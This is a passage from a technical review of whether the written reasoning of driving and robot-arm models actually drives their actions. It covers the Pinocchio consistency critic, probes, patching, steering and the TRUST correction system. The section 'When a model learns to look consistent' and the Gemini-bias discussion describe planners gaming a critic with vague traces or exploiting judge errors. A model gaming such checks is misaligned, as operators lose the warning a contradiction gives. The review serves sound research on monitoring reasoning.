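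The 46% for Alpamayo 1.5 is probably too low, though, because the side on which a path ends depends on the road as well as the manoeuvre. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example from the same model in which the trace describes a nudge to the left around a trash bin, but the path ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The lane bends right, and within it the car moves from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of centre, as the trace describes. Alpamayo's traces often concern such small moves, which a bend can easily hide. I would trust the contrast in the second row of the table more than the one in the first.

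### What people found in Alpamayo's traces

Before building their score, Foutter and colleagues compared the traces of Alpamayo 1.5 with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. They gave both versions the same inputs from 200 recorded drives with unusual events, without a route command. For each drive, they recorded whether the trace had changed. If it had, they noted whether the new trace was better, worse or about as good, and if it hadn't, whether it was correct. They separately compared the sideways and lengthways errors of the two trajectories.

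In Yu and colleagues' summary of this evaluation, reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory while the reasoning trace stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning quality and driving quality are only loosely connected.

The evaluation shows that better trajectories are not evidence of better reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about whether the trajectory depends on the trace. For example, both versions might write "slow down for the pedestrian" while training teaches the action head to brake at the right moment. The trajectory would improve without any change in the trace, yet the car might still be braking because of the trace. Testing for this dependence would require editing the traces of both versions and checking whether the trajectories change.

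To evaluate the finished model, Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of trace and trajectory from simulated drives and labelled each trace without looking at the trajectory. Fifty traces were unreliable, and 43 of those contained a claim that the images didn't support, such as describing a car as ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 had a trajectory that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. In the other 74, about half of all pairs, the trajectory followed a reliable trace. The sample favours variety over typical driving, and one person labelled most of it, so the rate on ordinary roads could be quite different.

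Reliability varied greatly with the kind of manoeuvre. Traces about keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but traces about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. A model's average score can therefore hide the decisions for which its traces are least reliable.

### Pinocchio, a critic for contradictions

People can't read the millions of outputs a model produces in training, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check them. This 4-billion-parameter vision-language model reads one pair at a time and gives a probability that the pair is consistent.

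The training set has 40,000 records, in equal parts from four sources:

- Gemini's own annotations of recorded drives, which are mostly consistent.
- Outputs of the planner before reinforcement learning, with whatever mistakes it made.
- Records in which software replaced the scene, justification, manoeuvre or trajectory with one from another drive.
- Records in which Gemini rewrote one part so that it subtly contradicted another.

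The last source is meant to stop the critic from relying on crude clues, so Gemini was asked for contradictions that a keyword search wouldn't find. Gemini then marked all five pairs in every record, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the trajectory and a speed chart. The prompt for this task included a warning that a path that swings sideways can still be lane keeping if the road bends, a case that endpoint comparisons misclassify.

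To find out whether Gemini's marks are any good, four people labelled 100 traces. Their agreement is expressed as Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each pass 80% of traces would agree in 68% of cases by chance. If they actually agree in 84% of cases, κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. The last column of the table gives Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent pairs, for 250 held-out labels.

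| Pair | Gemini matches the human majority | κ, Gemini and people | κ, people among themselves | Pinocchio's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene | 78 of 90 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Image and justification | 79 of 91 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 90 of 95 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Justification and trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

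(The totals fall short of 100 because the comparison leaves out ties among the four people.)

On four of the five pairs, Gemini agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. It agrees less well on whether the image supports the justification, where people also disagree a good deal. Foutter and colleagues report that Gemini still matches the majority there in 87% of cases, and they use its labels for all five pairs.

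Pinocchio's accuracy is measured against Gemini's labels, so its agreement with people is known only indirectly. If Gemini makes systematic errors, Pinocchio will tend to learn them, and they will be scored as correct.

Trajectories are difficult for other automatic judges too. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 of the 26 inconsistent pairs when given the trace and a list of positions, but it also flagged 15 of the 74 consistent ones. When it was also given the car's position relative to the lane, it found 21 inconsistent pairs and wrongly flagged only 4 consistent ones. A judge's verdict therefore depends a good deal on how the trajectory is presented.

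### Using agreement as a reward

Foutter and colleagues then used Pinocchio in reinforcement learning on about 100,000 driving situations. The reward for an output is

r = −ADE + Σ log P(consistent) + format reward

where the sum runs over the five pairs, and the format reward is +1 for a well-formed output and −10 otherwise. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this is a graded version of the trace score. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.05, it drops to −3.42. Repairing that single contradiction earns the model as much as bringing its path 2.9 metres closer to the human driver's on average, which is a strong incentive.

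The comparison models started from the same checkpoint and differed only in their reward. The training drives came from the United States, and the table gives results for about 20,000 drives in Germany. Apart from the ADE, the figures are percentages of outputs that Gemini judged consistent. The table omits consistency between justification and manoeuvre, which was 95% to 97% for every model.

| Reward | ADE | Image and scene | Image and justification | Manoeuvre and trajectory | Justification and trajectory | All five |
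|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 6.12 m | 48.0 | 68.5 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Accuracy of the trajectory | 4.17 m | 51.7 | 72.7 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| Match with a reference trace | 4.28 m | 76.9 | 89.9 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69.2 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 61.4 |

Training with Pinocchio gave the highest overall consistency, 3.9 points higher than training with the reward for matching a reference trace and 18 points higher than with the accuracy reward. ADE was 3.7% higher than with the accuracy reward (the paper reports about 5%). On 15,000 American drives, the lead over the reference-trace reward was smaller, at 2.4 points (64.8% against 62.4%).

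With this many drives, a gap of 3.9 points is too large to be sampling error. But the model trained with Pinocchio leads only because its trajectories fit the text better. It described the scene less accurately than the model trained to match reference traces. This roughly fits Pinocchio's accuracy, which is lowest on the pairs that involve the image.

With the accuracy reward, consistency rose from 27.7% to 43.4%, even though that reward ignores the text. Better trajectories presumably resemble sensible driving more often, and the text also tends to describe sensible driving, so the two agree more often without either depending on the other. Some of the increase with Pinocchio could have the same explanation.

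Another comparison model had a reward that does aim at dependence. It compares how probable the planned trajectory is after the model's own trace z with its average probability after K = 5 traces z̃ₖ that argue for a different manoeuvre:

r_swap = tanh( 10 · [ p(a | o, z) − (1/K) Σ p(a | o, z̃ₖ) ] )

A model that ignores its trace gets a swap reward of zero, because the probabilities are then equal. The model trained with this reward reached an overall consistency of only 43.9%, practically the same as with the accuracy reward. We can't tell from the consistency figures whether the swap reward failed to make the trajectory depend on the trace, or succeeded without raising the agreement score.

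A more serious problem is that Gemini wrote the reasoning traces for training, labelled the critic's examples and scored the final models. A planner trained against a critic that imitates Gemini may learn to exploit Gemini's mistakes, and Gemini would then score the result as an improvement. For the pair of justification and trajectory, Gemini's labels differed from the human majority in 11 of 94 cases, which leaves room for a bias of several points. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's errors carry over into the reward. They defend its use by comparing its labels with human ratings, but those ratings covered traces from the critic's training pool, not the outputs of planners optimised against the critic. A better check would be to have people rate a few hundred outputs of the final models without knowing which model wrote them.

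Part of the scoring could also be done without a large model as judge. Li and colleagues extract the objects that each step of a trace mentions and use two smaller vision networks to look for them in the image. One network estimates the probability p that the object is present, and the other tries to locate it, with confidence g. The object counts as present if the combined confidence, 0.7p + 0.3g, is above 0.6, and as absent if it is below 0.4. This would catch an invented pedestrian, but not a real traffic light with the wrong colour or a real car in the wrong lane, and mistakes of the latter kind are common in Alpamayo's traces.

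These tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether a more consistent planner would recover better from its own mistakes or make them worse by following a wrong trace more closely. Foutter and colleagues say the next step is to test in a closed-loop simulator.

### Hazards painted into 66 scenes

A slightly larger ADE may be acceptable because sound reasoning should help in rare situations. To test this, Foutter and colleagues took 66 of the German scenes and used an image generator to add one hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming car in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini compared each model's output before and after the change and gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the reasoning, the trajectory and the causal fit between them. Only 2 points counted as a success. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

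| Model | Reasoning responds | Trajectory responds | Both fit the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Trained to match a reference trace | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trained for accuracy | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

(The percentages for Alpamayo 1.5 only fit a total of 65, perhaps because Gemini couldn't score one of its outputs.)

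In the last column, the paper reports a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, based on five successes against three. If each of the eight successes were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.4 to 6.6, so the result is compatible with Pinocchio training having lowered the success rate. Judging a single scene differently would also change the reported improvement.

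The trajectories give somewhat better evidence. The model trained with Pinocchio responded to 21 hazards and Alpamayo 1.5 to 10, a difference of 16 percentage points with a standard error of 7. But these two models differ in much more than the critic. The model trained for accuracy is the fair comparison because it started from the same checkpoint as the Pinocchio model. It responded to 16 hazards, and the difference between 16 and 21 could easily be due to chance.

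Alpamayo 1.5 may also have been at a disadvantage. It normally reads images from four cameras at several moments in time, but the generator altered the front camera's picture, so a cyclist could appear in one image and be missing from the others. Foutter and colleagues treat the numbers as a directional signal because none of the models had seen generated images in training. They also stress that every model did badly.

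The individual cases are still useful as illustrations. When a cyclist appeared in the road, the model trained for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but then sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The model trained with Pinocchio wrote that it would slow down and then slowed down.

Manalu and colleagues ran the opposite experiment on real drives. They erased the object that a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and reran the model. The new traces never mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the text does depend on the image. The new trajectories reflected the removal less reliably. In one case, after the researchers removed a stopped truck, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, but its planned path stayed nearly the same.

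### When a model learns to look consistent

A contradiction between the reasoning trace and the trajectory shows an operator that something is wrong. Training that penalises contradictions may remove this warning without fixing the fault. As with NVIDIA's agreement reward, the planner may only learn to describe the trajectory it would have planned anyway.

The model can also raise its consistency score by making fewer specific claims. Under Gemini's instructions, a justification counts as consistent with the trajectory if it is too vague to make a specific claim about movement. "The car proceeds with care" therefore passes with almost any path, while "the car brakes to a stop before the crossing" can fail. The reward for matching a reference trace limits this, because vague text should match a specific reference poorly. Higher consistency could still partly reflect less specific traces, and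 counting the concrete claims per trace before and after training would show whether it does. Foutter and colleagues warn more generally that a badly calibrated critic can push training towards spurious consistency. They propose training the critic carefully, but that doesn't help if the critic learns the rule about vague text.

Some evidence from outside robotics suggests that agreement and sensitivity can move in opposite directions. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) trained four vision-language models on written rationales for their judgements of images. After training, agreement between rationale and decision rose from 90.3% to 99.1% on average, but the models' sensitivity to changes in the visual evidence cited in the rationale fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. The training used examples rather than a reward for consistency, so the result shows only that such a trade-off can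 happen.

*RFEval* (2026) tests text-only language models and scores consistency and causal influence separately. Most of the unfaithful outputs it found failed on consistency, so reading the text would have caught them. This supports using the consistency check, which is the easier of the two to run. *RFEval* also found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful.

The missing measurement would take little extra work for the planner trained with Pinocchio. The software needed for the swap reward already inserts a trace for a different manoeuvre and computes the probability of the original trajectory. Running it on the planner before and after training with Pinocchio would show whether the trajectory came to depend more on the trace as agreement rose.

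## Looking for plans in the network's internal activations

Most of the tests so far start from a plan that the model outputs. A model may also work out later steps in its activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, without outputting them. Suppose a robot with the instruction "put the bowl in the drawer" faces a closed drawer. While the arm reaches for the handle, the network may already encode that the bowl comes next. Or it may encode only what the arm needs to reach the handle, and start using information about the bowl once the camera shows an open drawer. The robot would move the same way in either case.

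Activations count as a plan only if they contain information about a later step and the network uses that information. A vector that encodes "the gripper is closing" isn't a plan, even if the robot fails without it, because it describes a movement already under way. A copy of the instruction isn't a plan either, because it states the goal but not the steps.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on recorded activations. The simplest kind is

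p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, σ is the logistic function, and w and b are fitted to labelled examples. For the drawer, researchers could record h in many runs while the arm reaches for the handle, and label each recording by whether the robot then fetched the bowl. If w · h + b comes to 2 for a new recording, the probe predicts the bowl with a probability of 0.88.

High accuracy on new recordings shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because w is part of the probe, not the network. The probe may also have found something simpler than a plan. For example, if the recordings without the bowl come from the task "open the drawer", the instructions differ, and a probe that detects the word "bowl" will score perfectly.

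Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLA models in over 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated, in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Their probes identified the category of a model's prompt with over 99% accuracy. They take this as evidence that the models still connect the instruction to the scene, and conclude that failures after someone moves an object arise later, in the part of the network that produces actions. But a probe can distinguish kinds of prompt without any information about where the object is. Recovering the moved object's position from the backbone with a probe would support the conclusion much better.

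Another of their experiments shows how information can be present without being used. In the last layer of π0.5's action head, they looked for the 20 numbers, out of 1,024, that best separate four tasks. A classifier on this layer identified the task in 71.9% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. They then copied the 20 numbers from a run of one task into a run of another. If the network chose its goal from these numbers, the robot should have switched tasks. On three of five task pairs it completed its original task every time, and on a fourth in 67% of runs. The numbers indicate the goal, but at this layer they don't seem to determine it. (Copying 15 numbers related to movement had just as little effect, so the edits may simply have been too small.)

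### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation vector rarely has one meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the meanings by rewriting the vector as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once:

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b

In Grant and colleagues' versions, z has four or eight times as many entries as h, and TopK keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Suppose feature 12 is active whenever the gripper closes around something. Researchers can set it to zero during a run and see whether the robot still grasps the bowl. This intervention is needed to test whether the network uses the information, because finding the feature shows only that the information is present.

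A search for plans among an autoencoder's features could miss information the robot depends on, even if the autoencoder reconstructs the activations almost perfectly. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports an autoencoder for OpenVLA that captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations at layer 16. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction reduced the success rate from 68% to zero. OpenVLA outputs movements as binned tokens, so a small error can lead to the wrong bin.

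Grant and colleagues found features for 79 concepts, such as "open", "put" and "wine bottle". In π0.5, the top feature for "open" perfectly separated the two LIBERO-Long tasks that involve opening from the other eight. However, nearly every task in that suite has its own scene, so a feature that responds to a piece of furniture would separate them equally well. The scoring also reduced each run to one value per feature, discarding when the feature was active, so a feature that anticipates opening a drawer would look the same as one that responds to an open drawer.

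Jin and colleagues use timing to choose which features to test. Their software finds key moments in the gripper's path by choosing the fewest points that reproduce the path when joined by straight lines. It groups similar moments into events, such as a grasp or a release, and ranks features by whether their activity jumps, drops or peaks at an event. The researchers then set the top-ranked features to zero, one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the features.

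| Location of the features | No edit | Event features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, backbone (four layers) | 97 | 94 to 96 | 96 |
| π0.5, action head (four layers) | 96 | 0 to 15 | 73 to 96 |

OpenVLA clearly uses some of its event features. In the action head of π0.5, removing features that were active throughout the task did as much damage as removing event features, so the collapse is weak evidence that event features matter in particular. In the backbone, where a plan seems more likely, removing a single feature had little effect, perhaps because several features carry the same information.

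The method looks for features that change at the moment of an event, so it finds features that describe the present. A feature that became active three seconds before each grasp would score poorly. The same software could look for features that anticipate events if the scoring window were moved back by a few seconds. This search would need scenes in which the same movement can lead to different events. The robot nearly always approaches the bowl before grasping it, so a feature that only tracks the approach could otherwise be mistaken for one that anticipates the grasp.

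### Activation patching

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers copy activations from one run into another and measure what changes. Suppose a model predicts a recorded movement with an error of 0.10 when given the correct instruction, "pick up the left plate", and 0.40 when given "pick up the right plate". The researchers rerun the model with the wrong instruction but replace its layer 3 activations with those from the correct run. If the error falls to 0.15, layer 3 carries most of the information about which plate to pick up, and the later layers use it.

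Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied this method to the action heads of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. For 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO-Long, they replaced words in the instruction with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions, named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. Reversing directions and deleting the instruction had strong effects on both models, while synonyms and absent objects had rather little effect. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the first third of the layers. In π0.5, they were spread over the earliest layers and some of the later ones.

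Much of this map comes from attribution patching, which saves computing time by estimating the effect of a patch from gradients. For GR00T, the estimates agreed closely with real patches (a correlation of 0.95). For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09, and the estimate had the wrong sign for reversed directions. The π0.5 map is therefore reliable only where the researchers also ran real patches. The paper's explanation of positive and negative effects is also inconsistent, so it is safer to rely on the size of an effect than on its sign.

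This study did not run a robot and always compared the predictions with the original demonstration. It shows that the instruction influences the next action chunk, but not that the model understands the instruction. In a small test by Grant and colleagues, π0.5 still completed the task in 29 of 30 runs when the instruction told it not to. Neither result concerns later steps.

Grant and colleagues recorded the activations in the last two layers of π0.5's action head while the robot did one task, then copied them in at every time step while the robot faced a different scene and task. In 99.6% of 1,968 runs, the robot's movements resembled those for the first task more than those for the second. When they repeated the experiment on a real arm and moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the model learns "coordinate-bound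 motor programs", movements tied to fixed places in the workspace.

The patch itself could produce this result. After the last layer, the network only has to convert the activations into movements, so whoever replaces them has practically replaced the movements. The paper's own formula for the patched output makes this clear:

x = a_source + (ε_destination − ε_source)

a_source is the recorded action chunk, and the two ε are the noise samples from which the chunks started. With the same starting noise, the patched model reproduced the recorded action exactly. A recording of motor commands would also go to the old position every time. Without the patch, the same policy reached the displaced object when given the instruction for the recorded task, so it did not normally move to fixed coordinates in that test.

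Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark that also suggests π0.5 depends heavily on familiar object positions. The model's success rate fell from over 90% to at most 38% after objects had moved. This result doesn't show where in the network the problem arises.

The figures were lower for the other models, such as 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues attribute the SmolVLA result to the model's architecture, whose action-head layers alternate between reading the backbone and reading the actions in progress. But their patch could replace only part of each SmolVLA layer's output, which might also explain the weaker effect.

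### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations while the robot runs:

h′ = h + αv

For example, v could be the average activation in fast runs minus the average in slow runs. If adding v speeds up the arm and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, that is evidence that later layers use this kind of information, though the network might never produce so strong a signal by itself.

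Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer the model through individual neurons. Part of each transformer layer computes a weighted sum, Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ, where wᵢ is a fixed vector for neuron i. Comparing wᵢ with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more probable. The researchers selected neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and set their weights fᵢ to a constant. In OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, setting the "fast" neurons produced 27.7% more gripper movement on average than setting the "slow" ones. Setting the "up" neurons only in the late layers worked almost as well as setting them in all layers, while setting them only in the early layers had very little effect.

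Speed and height are properties of the current movement, so these neurons do not represent a plan. Häon and colleagues also found action tokens among the top words of neurons in every layer. They infer that the model has no sharp transition from task reasoning to control. If so, there may be no separate planning stage to find, although this evidence comes from the network's weights, not its activity during a task.

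Two other studies come closer to goals. According to Grant and colleagues, *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with steering. It uses a linear probe to measure a property and then makes the smallest change to the activations that moves the reading to a desired value y. For a probe w · h + b, that change is

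δ = (y − w · h − b) · w / ‖w‖²

Buurmeijer and colleagues used this method to change which object π0.5 chose and how the robot grasped it. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone that the activations influence the robot's actions. The choice of object is part of a plan, but it concerns only the robot's next step.

In the other study, Grant and colleagues ran their own test of goals, using scenes where several tasks were possible. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, edited the backbone's activations at the positions of the instruction, and counted how often the robot completed the chosen task.

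| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler only | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler, activations copied from the true instruction | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | | | |
| Filler, average difference added at each position | | 26 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
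| Filler, one direction added | 113 of 150 | 0 of 150 | | | |
| Filler, random vector of equal length | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |

In π0.5, editing a single direction in one early layer restored most of the performance. The edit worked at layers 2 and 5 of the backbone, whereas a first attempt at layers 9 and 13 failed. This is good evidence that the network represents the goal in a compact form and acts on it. But the edit supplies only what the instruction would have, so the robot could still choose each step from the current images without planning ahead. Grant and colleagues also note that they supplied a goal where none was present and did not test the edit against a competing instruction.

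### Are later steps encoded in advance?

A model that outputs a chunk of 50 actions at once must represent the movement some way into the future. Evidence of a longer plan therefore has to concern events after the chunk ends. Several results in Grant and colleagues' study are relevant, but all have simpler explanations than a longer plan.

Probes on OpenVLA-OFT predicted how long a run would last, with an average R² of 0.87. Different tasks typically take different lengths of time, so a probe can predict a run's length by recognising the task. Other probes recovered the robot's state from SmolVLA's action head 4.5 times as well as from its backbone. Their label, "h=10", may mean that they predict the state ten steps ahead. Even if so, the arm's position ten steps later follows largely from its present position and speed.

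The timing of edits gives more suggestive evidence of planning. In GR00T N1.5, removing features only in the early part of a run lowered success from 100% to 70.3%, nearly as much as removing them throughout (69.5%). Removing them only in the middle or late part left success at about 86%. A model that formed a plan at the start would show this pattern, but so would a model without a plan, because early errors put the arm in unfamiliar positions, while late errors come after most of the task is done.

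Grant and colleagues also shuffled the time steps of the recorded activations before copying them into π0.5. The movements still resembled the recorded task in 87% of 54 runs, compared with 100% in the original order. The measure compares the direction of movement, and jumbled pieces of one task may still resemble that task more than another, so this result doesn't show that the order of steps is unimportant to the model.

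There is also reason to expect little long-range planning in many of these models, because they read only the current images and robot state and keep no activations from one chunk to the next. Even if such a model represented "the bowl comes next" while reaching for the handle, that representation would be gone by the chunk in which the arm fetches the bowl. Representing a later step would help only when that step affects the present movement. For instance, a robot should grip a mug differently depending on whether it will hang the mug on a hook or put it on a shelf.

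The activations just before a robot grasps a mug would be a good place to look for a plan. A tester could train a probe on them to predict whether the mug will go on a hook or a shelf, then check whether the probe also works with instructions that don't name the destination, such as "put the mug where the others are". The tester could then copy the activations from a hook run into a shelf run for a single action chunk and see whether the grip changes. The patch would have to go into the backbone or an early layer of the action head, because a later patch could merely replace the movement.

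### Generative Plan Latents

A tester knows where to look for a plan when designers build it into the model as a vector. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (October 2026) uses a short vector z, called a Generative Plan Latent, to specify a decision such as which object to grasp. A frozen backbone turns the image and instruction into a vector c. A small flow-matching network then draws z from a distribution p(z | c), and another network converts z into eight extra input tokens for the action model. The action model, a lightly adapted π0, also receives the camera images.

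Starting from noise lets the network represent several good options instead of their average, as in a flow-matching action head. In one test, a robot could grasp a square object from either of two perpendicular directions. A network trained to minimise squared error produced only plans that missed the object. The flow-matching network produced both valid grasps, though 14% of its grasps were invalid.

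To steer the plan, the researchers train a small classifier q that estimates, at each stage between noise and finished plan, whether the plan will have a requested property y. They add its gradient to the flow:

v′(zₜ, t, c) = v(zₜ, t, c) + g · ∇ log q(y | zₜ, t, c)

Suppose two identical cubes lie on a table and the instruction doesn't specify which one. With g = 0, the flow leads to plans for either cube. If the request is for the left cube, a larger g pushes zₜ towards values that q associates with that cube. Neither the plan generator nor the action model needs retraining.

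With 96 runs at each guidance strength, the share that followed the request rose from 0.48, about chance with two cubes, to 0.94. Applying the same kind of guidance to the 128 numbers of π0's action chunk, in a version without a plan, produced no reliable gain. The plan represents the choice of cube in a few numbers, while the action chunk spreads it over many small movements.

Only z changed, so this is direct evidence that the plan drives the action. When the researchers gave the robot a written command for one cube and a plan for the other, the arm followed the plan in all 240 runs. They had designed the task so that the image and the original instruction left the choice of cube open, which made the plan the natural source of that information for the action model.

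They turn this condition into a measure of how redundant a plan is:

R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

Here m is the number of equally common options, and H(y | c) is the cross-entropy error of a probe that predicts the decision from c. With two cubes, a probe that can only guess has an error of ln 2, or 0.69, which gives R = 0. If the probe's error is 0.10, R is 0.86, and the plan adds little to what the action model can already infer.

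A test on LIBERO scenes, using instructions that didn't name the target, supports the idea. When the training demonstrations followed π0.5's habits, R was 0.47, and requesting one option instead of the other changed the share of runs that chose it by 0.19. When the researchers replaced these demonstrations with pairs that showed both options in the same scene, R fell to zero and the effect of a request rose to 0.65. Across five mixtures of the two kinds of data, the effect was always stronger when R was lower. This also fits DeepThinkVLA, whose trace had its largest measured effect when the instruction was wrong.

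In another experiment, the target disappeared from the camera image partway through the task. A robot that kept its earlier plan did up to 36 points better than the standard π0 and also outperformed a version that generated a new plan from each degraded image. Here an earlier decision does guide later movements, because the designers gave the model a way to retain it.

On LIBERO, the plan interface lowered the rate of successful grasps by 0.27, even when the plan wasn't redundant. The results matched none of the four effect sizes that the researchers had predicted in advance. All the experiments were simulations.

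### A second copy of the model as a check

The plan vectors in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) pose a harder problem because nobody chose their meaning. The model generates several "continuous thoughts" one after another, compresses them into a code, and decodes the code into input for the action chunks. Wu, Matsushima and Ota argue that better actions don't prove such vectors are good reasoning, and that another model should be able to use them.

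Their training procedure therefore includes a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. This teacher receives the first model's code, decodes it, and predicts the same actions. Its error becomes part of the training objective:

L_verify = E ‖v_teacher(o, x, aₜ, t; code) − u‖²

where o is the observation, x the instruction, aₜ the noisy action and u the correct direction for the flow. The idea is that a code private to one model would be useless to the other.

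But the teacher also receives the observation and the instruction, so L_verify might be low even if the teacher ignores the code. The teacher is also closely related to the first model, so it may be able to use a code that a separately trained model could not. It would be more informative to measure how much the teacher's error rises when it gets a code from a different scene. Swapping codes in the same way while the robot is moving would show whether the finished model uses the code.

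On LIBERO-PRO, which changes objects, positions, wording and tasks, Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 64.0% for their method, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. The gain was largest when objects had moved (39.3% against 26.8%) or the task had changed (37.1% against 24.8%), where replaying a familiar movement fails. On two real robots, the method improved the completion of subtasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5. As with written traces, though, learning to produce the vectors could improve the backbone even if the action model did not use them at run time.

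Wu and colleagues also plot how the thoughts develop over pairs of runs that start from the same scene but have different instructions, so differences between the plots reflect the task. Like a probe, these plots can show that the vectors contain information about the task, but not that the actions depend on it.

### Steering a plan without being able to read it

In the main experiments of *Reasoning as a Distribution*, the designers chose what each number in the plan stands for, so anyone who knows the scheme can read the plan. The paper also tests a plan whose numbers have no preassigned meaning. An autoencoder compresses the gripper's future path from the demonstrations into two numbers, without any labels for objects or decisions, so the plan encodes future movement by construction. Steering this plan led the robot to the requested cube in 78% of runs, compared with 50% for the standard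 π0. The rate rose to 92% when the action model received the code of the correct path.

An operator can't interpret the code (0.3, −1.2) just by looking at it. The classifier used for steering can estimate which cube the code leads to, because the researchers trained it to do so, but it can't predict whether the arm will knock over a glass on the way. Steering requires only one property that changes as intended when researchers shift the code in the right direction, while reading a plan requires knowing everything in it that matters for the task, including properties that nobody thought to label.

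The classifier's label may also be wrong in a way that steering doesn't reveal. If the left cube is always nearer to the robot, a direction that encodes "near" will steer the arm to the left cube as reliably as one that encodes "left", and the error will appear only in layouts where the left cube is farther away.

Jin and colleagues changed a robot's behavior using a feature whose meaning remains unclear. They amplified individual features in π0.5's action head by a factor of 1.5 while the robot moved a bowl. Amplifying feature 948, which they had picked at random, made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 trials.

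## Using the plan to monitor and correct a running system

Anyone who wants to rely on a written plan while a robot is working needs to know whether wrong reasoning can be caught and improved in time, and whether the improvement changes how the robot moves. Karnik and colleagues call these properties correctability and actionability.

Two examples show the difference between correctable and actionable reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was about to turn left at a yellow arrow, but its trace gave the green light for straight traffic as a reason to accelerate. When the researchers inserted a trace that identified the arrow and the need to stop, the model planned to slow down, and its average displacement error (for the best of six predicted paths) fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. In the other scene, DeepThinkVLA's trace wrongly described the arm as already grasping the cream cheese. Correcting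 this error barely changed the action chunk, so the reasoning was correctable but not actionable.

### TRUST: correcting a trace while the model writes it

Karnik and colleagues built a system called TRUST to make such corrections automatically. It adds a second network, the value model, which estimates

V(o, r₁…rₜ) = P(the finished trace will be correct | o, r₁…rₜ)

where o is the observation and r₁ to rₜ are the tokens written so far. The value model needs no access to the policy's weights, and the policy itself stays unchanged. The training data come from the policy's own traces:

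1. The policy writes six traces for each scene, with extra randomness so that they differ.
2. Software keeps the scene if at least two traces contradict each other, for example about the colour of a light.
3. A judge, the vision-language model Claude Opus 5, marks each trace as correct, incorrect or unclear. A correct trace describes the scene truthfully and proposes suitable behaviour. Unclear traces are dropped.
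4. The value model learns to predict the mark from the observation and the beginning of the trace.

This produced about 49,000 traces for driving and 47,000 for the robot arm.

While the policy writes, TRUST compares V with a threshold after every token. If V is high enough, the policy continues as usual. If V is too low, TRUST takes the ten most probable next tokens and changes their probabilities:

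p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp( β [ g(w) − ḡ ] )

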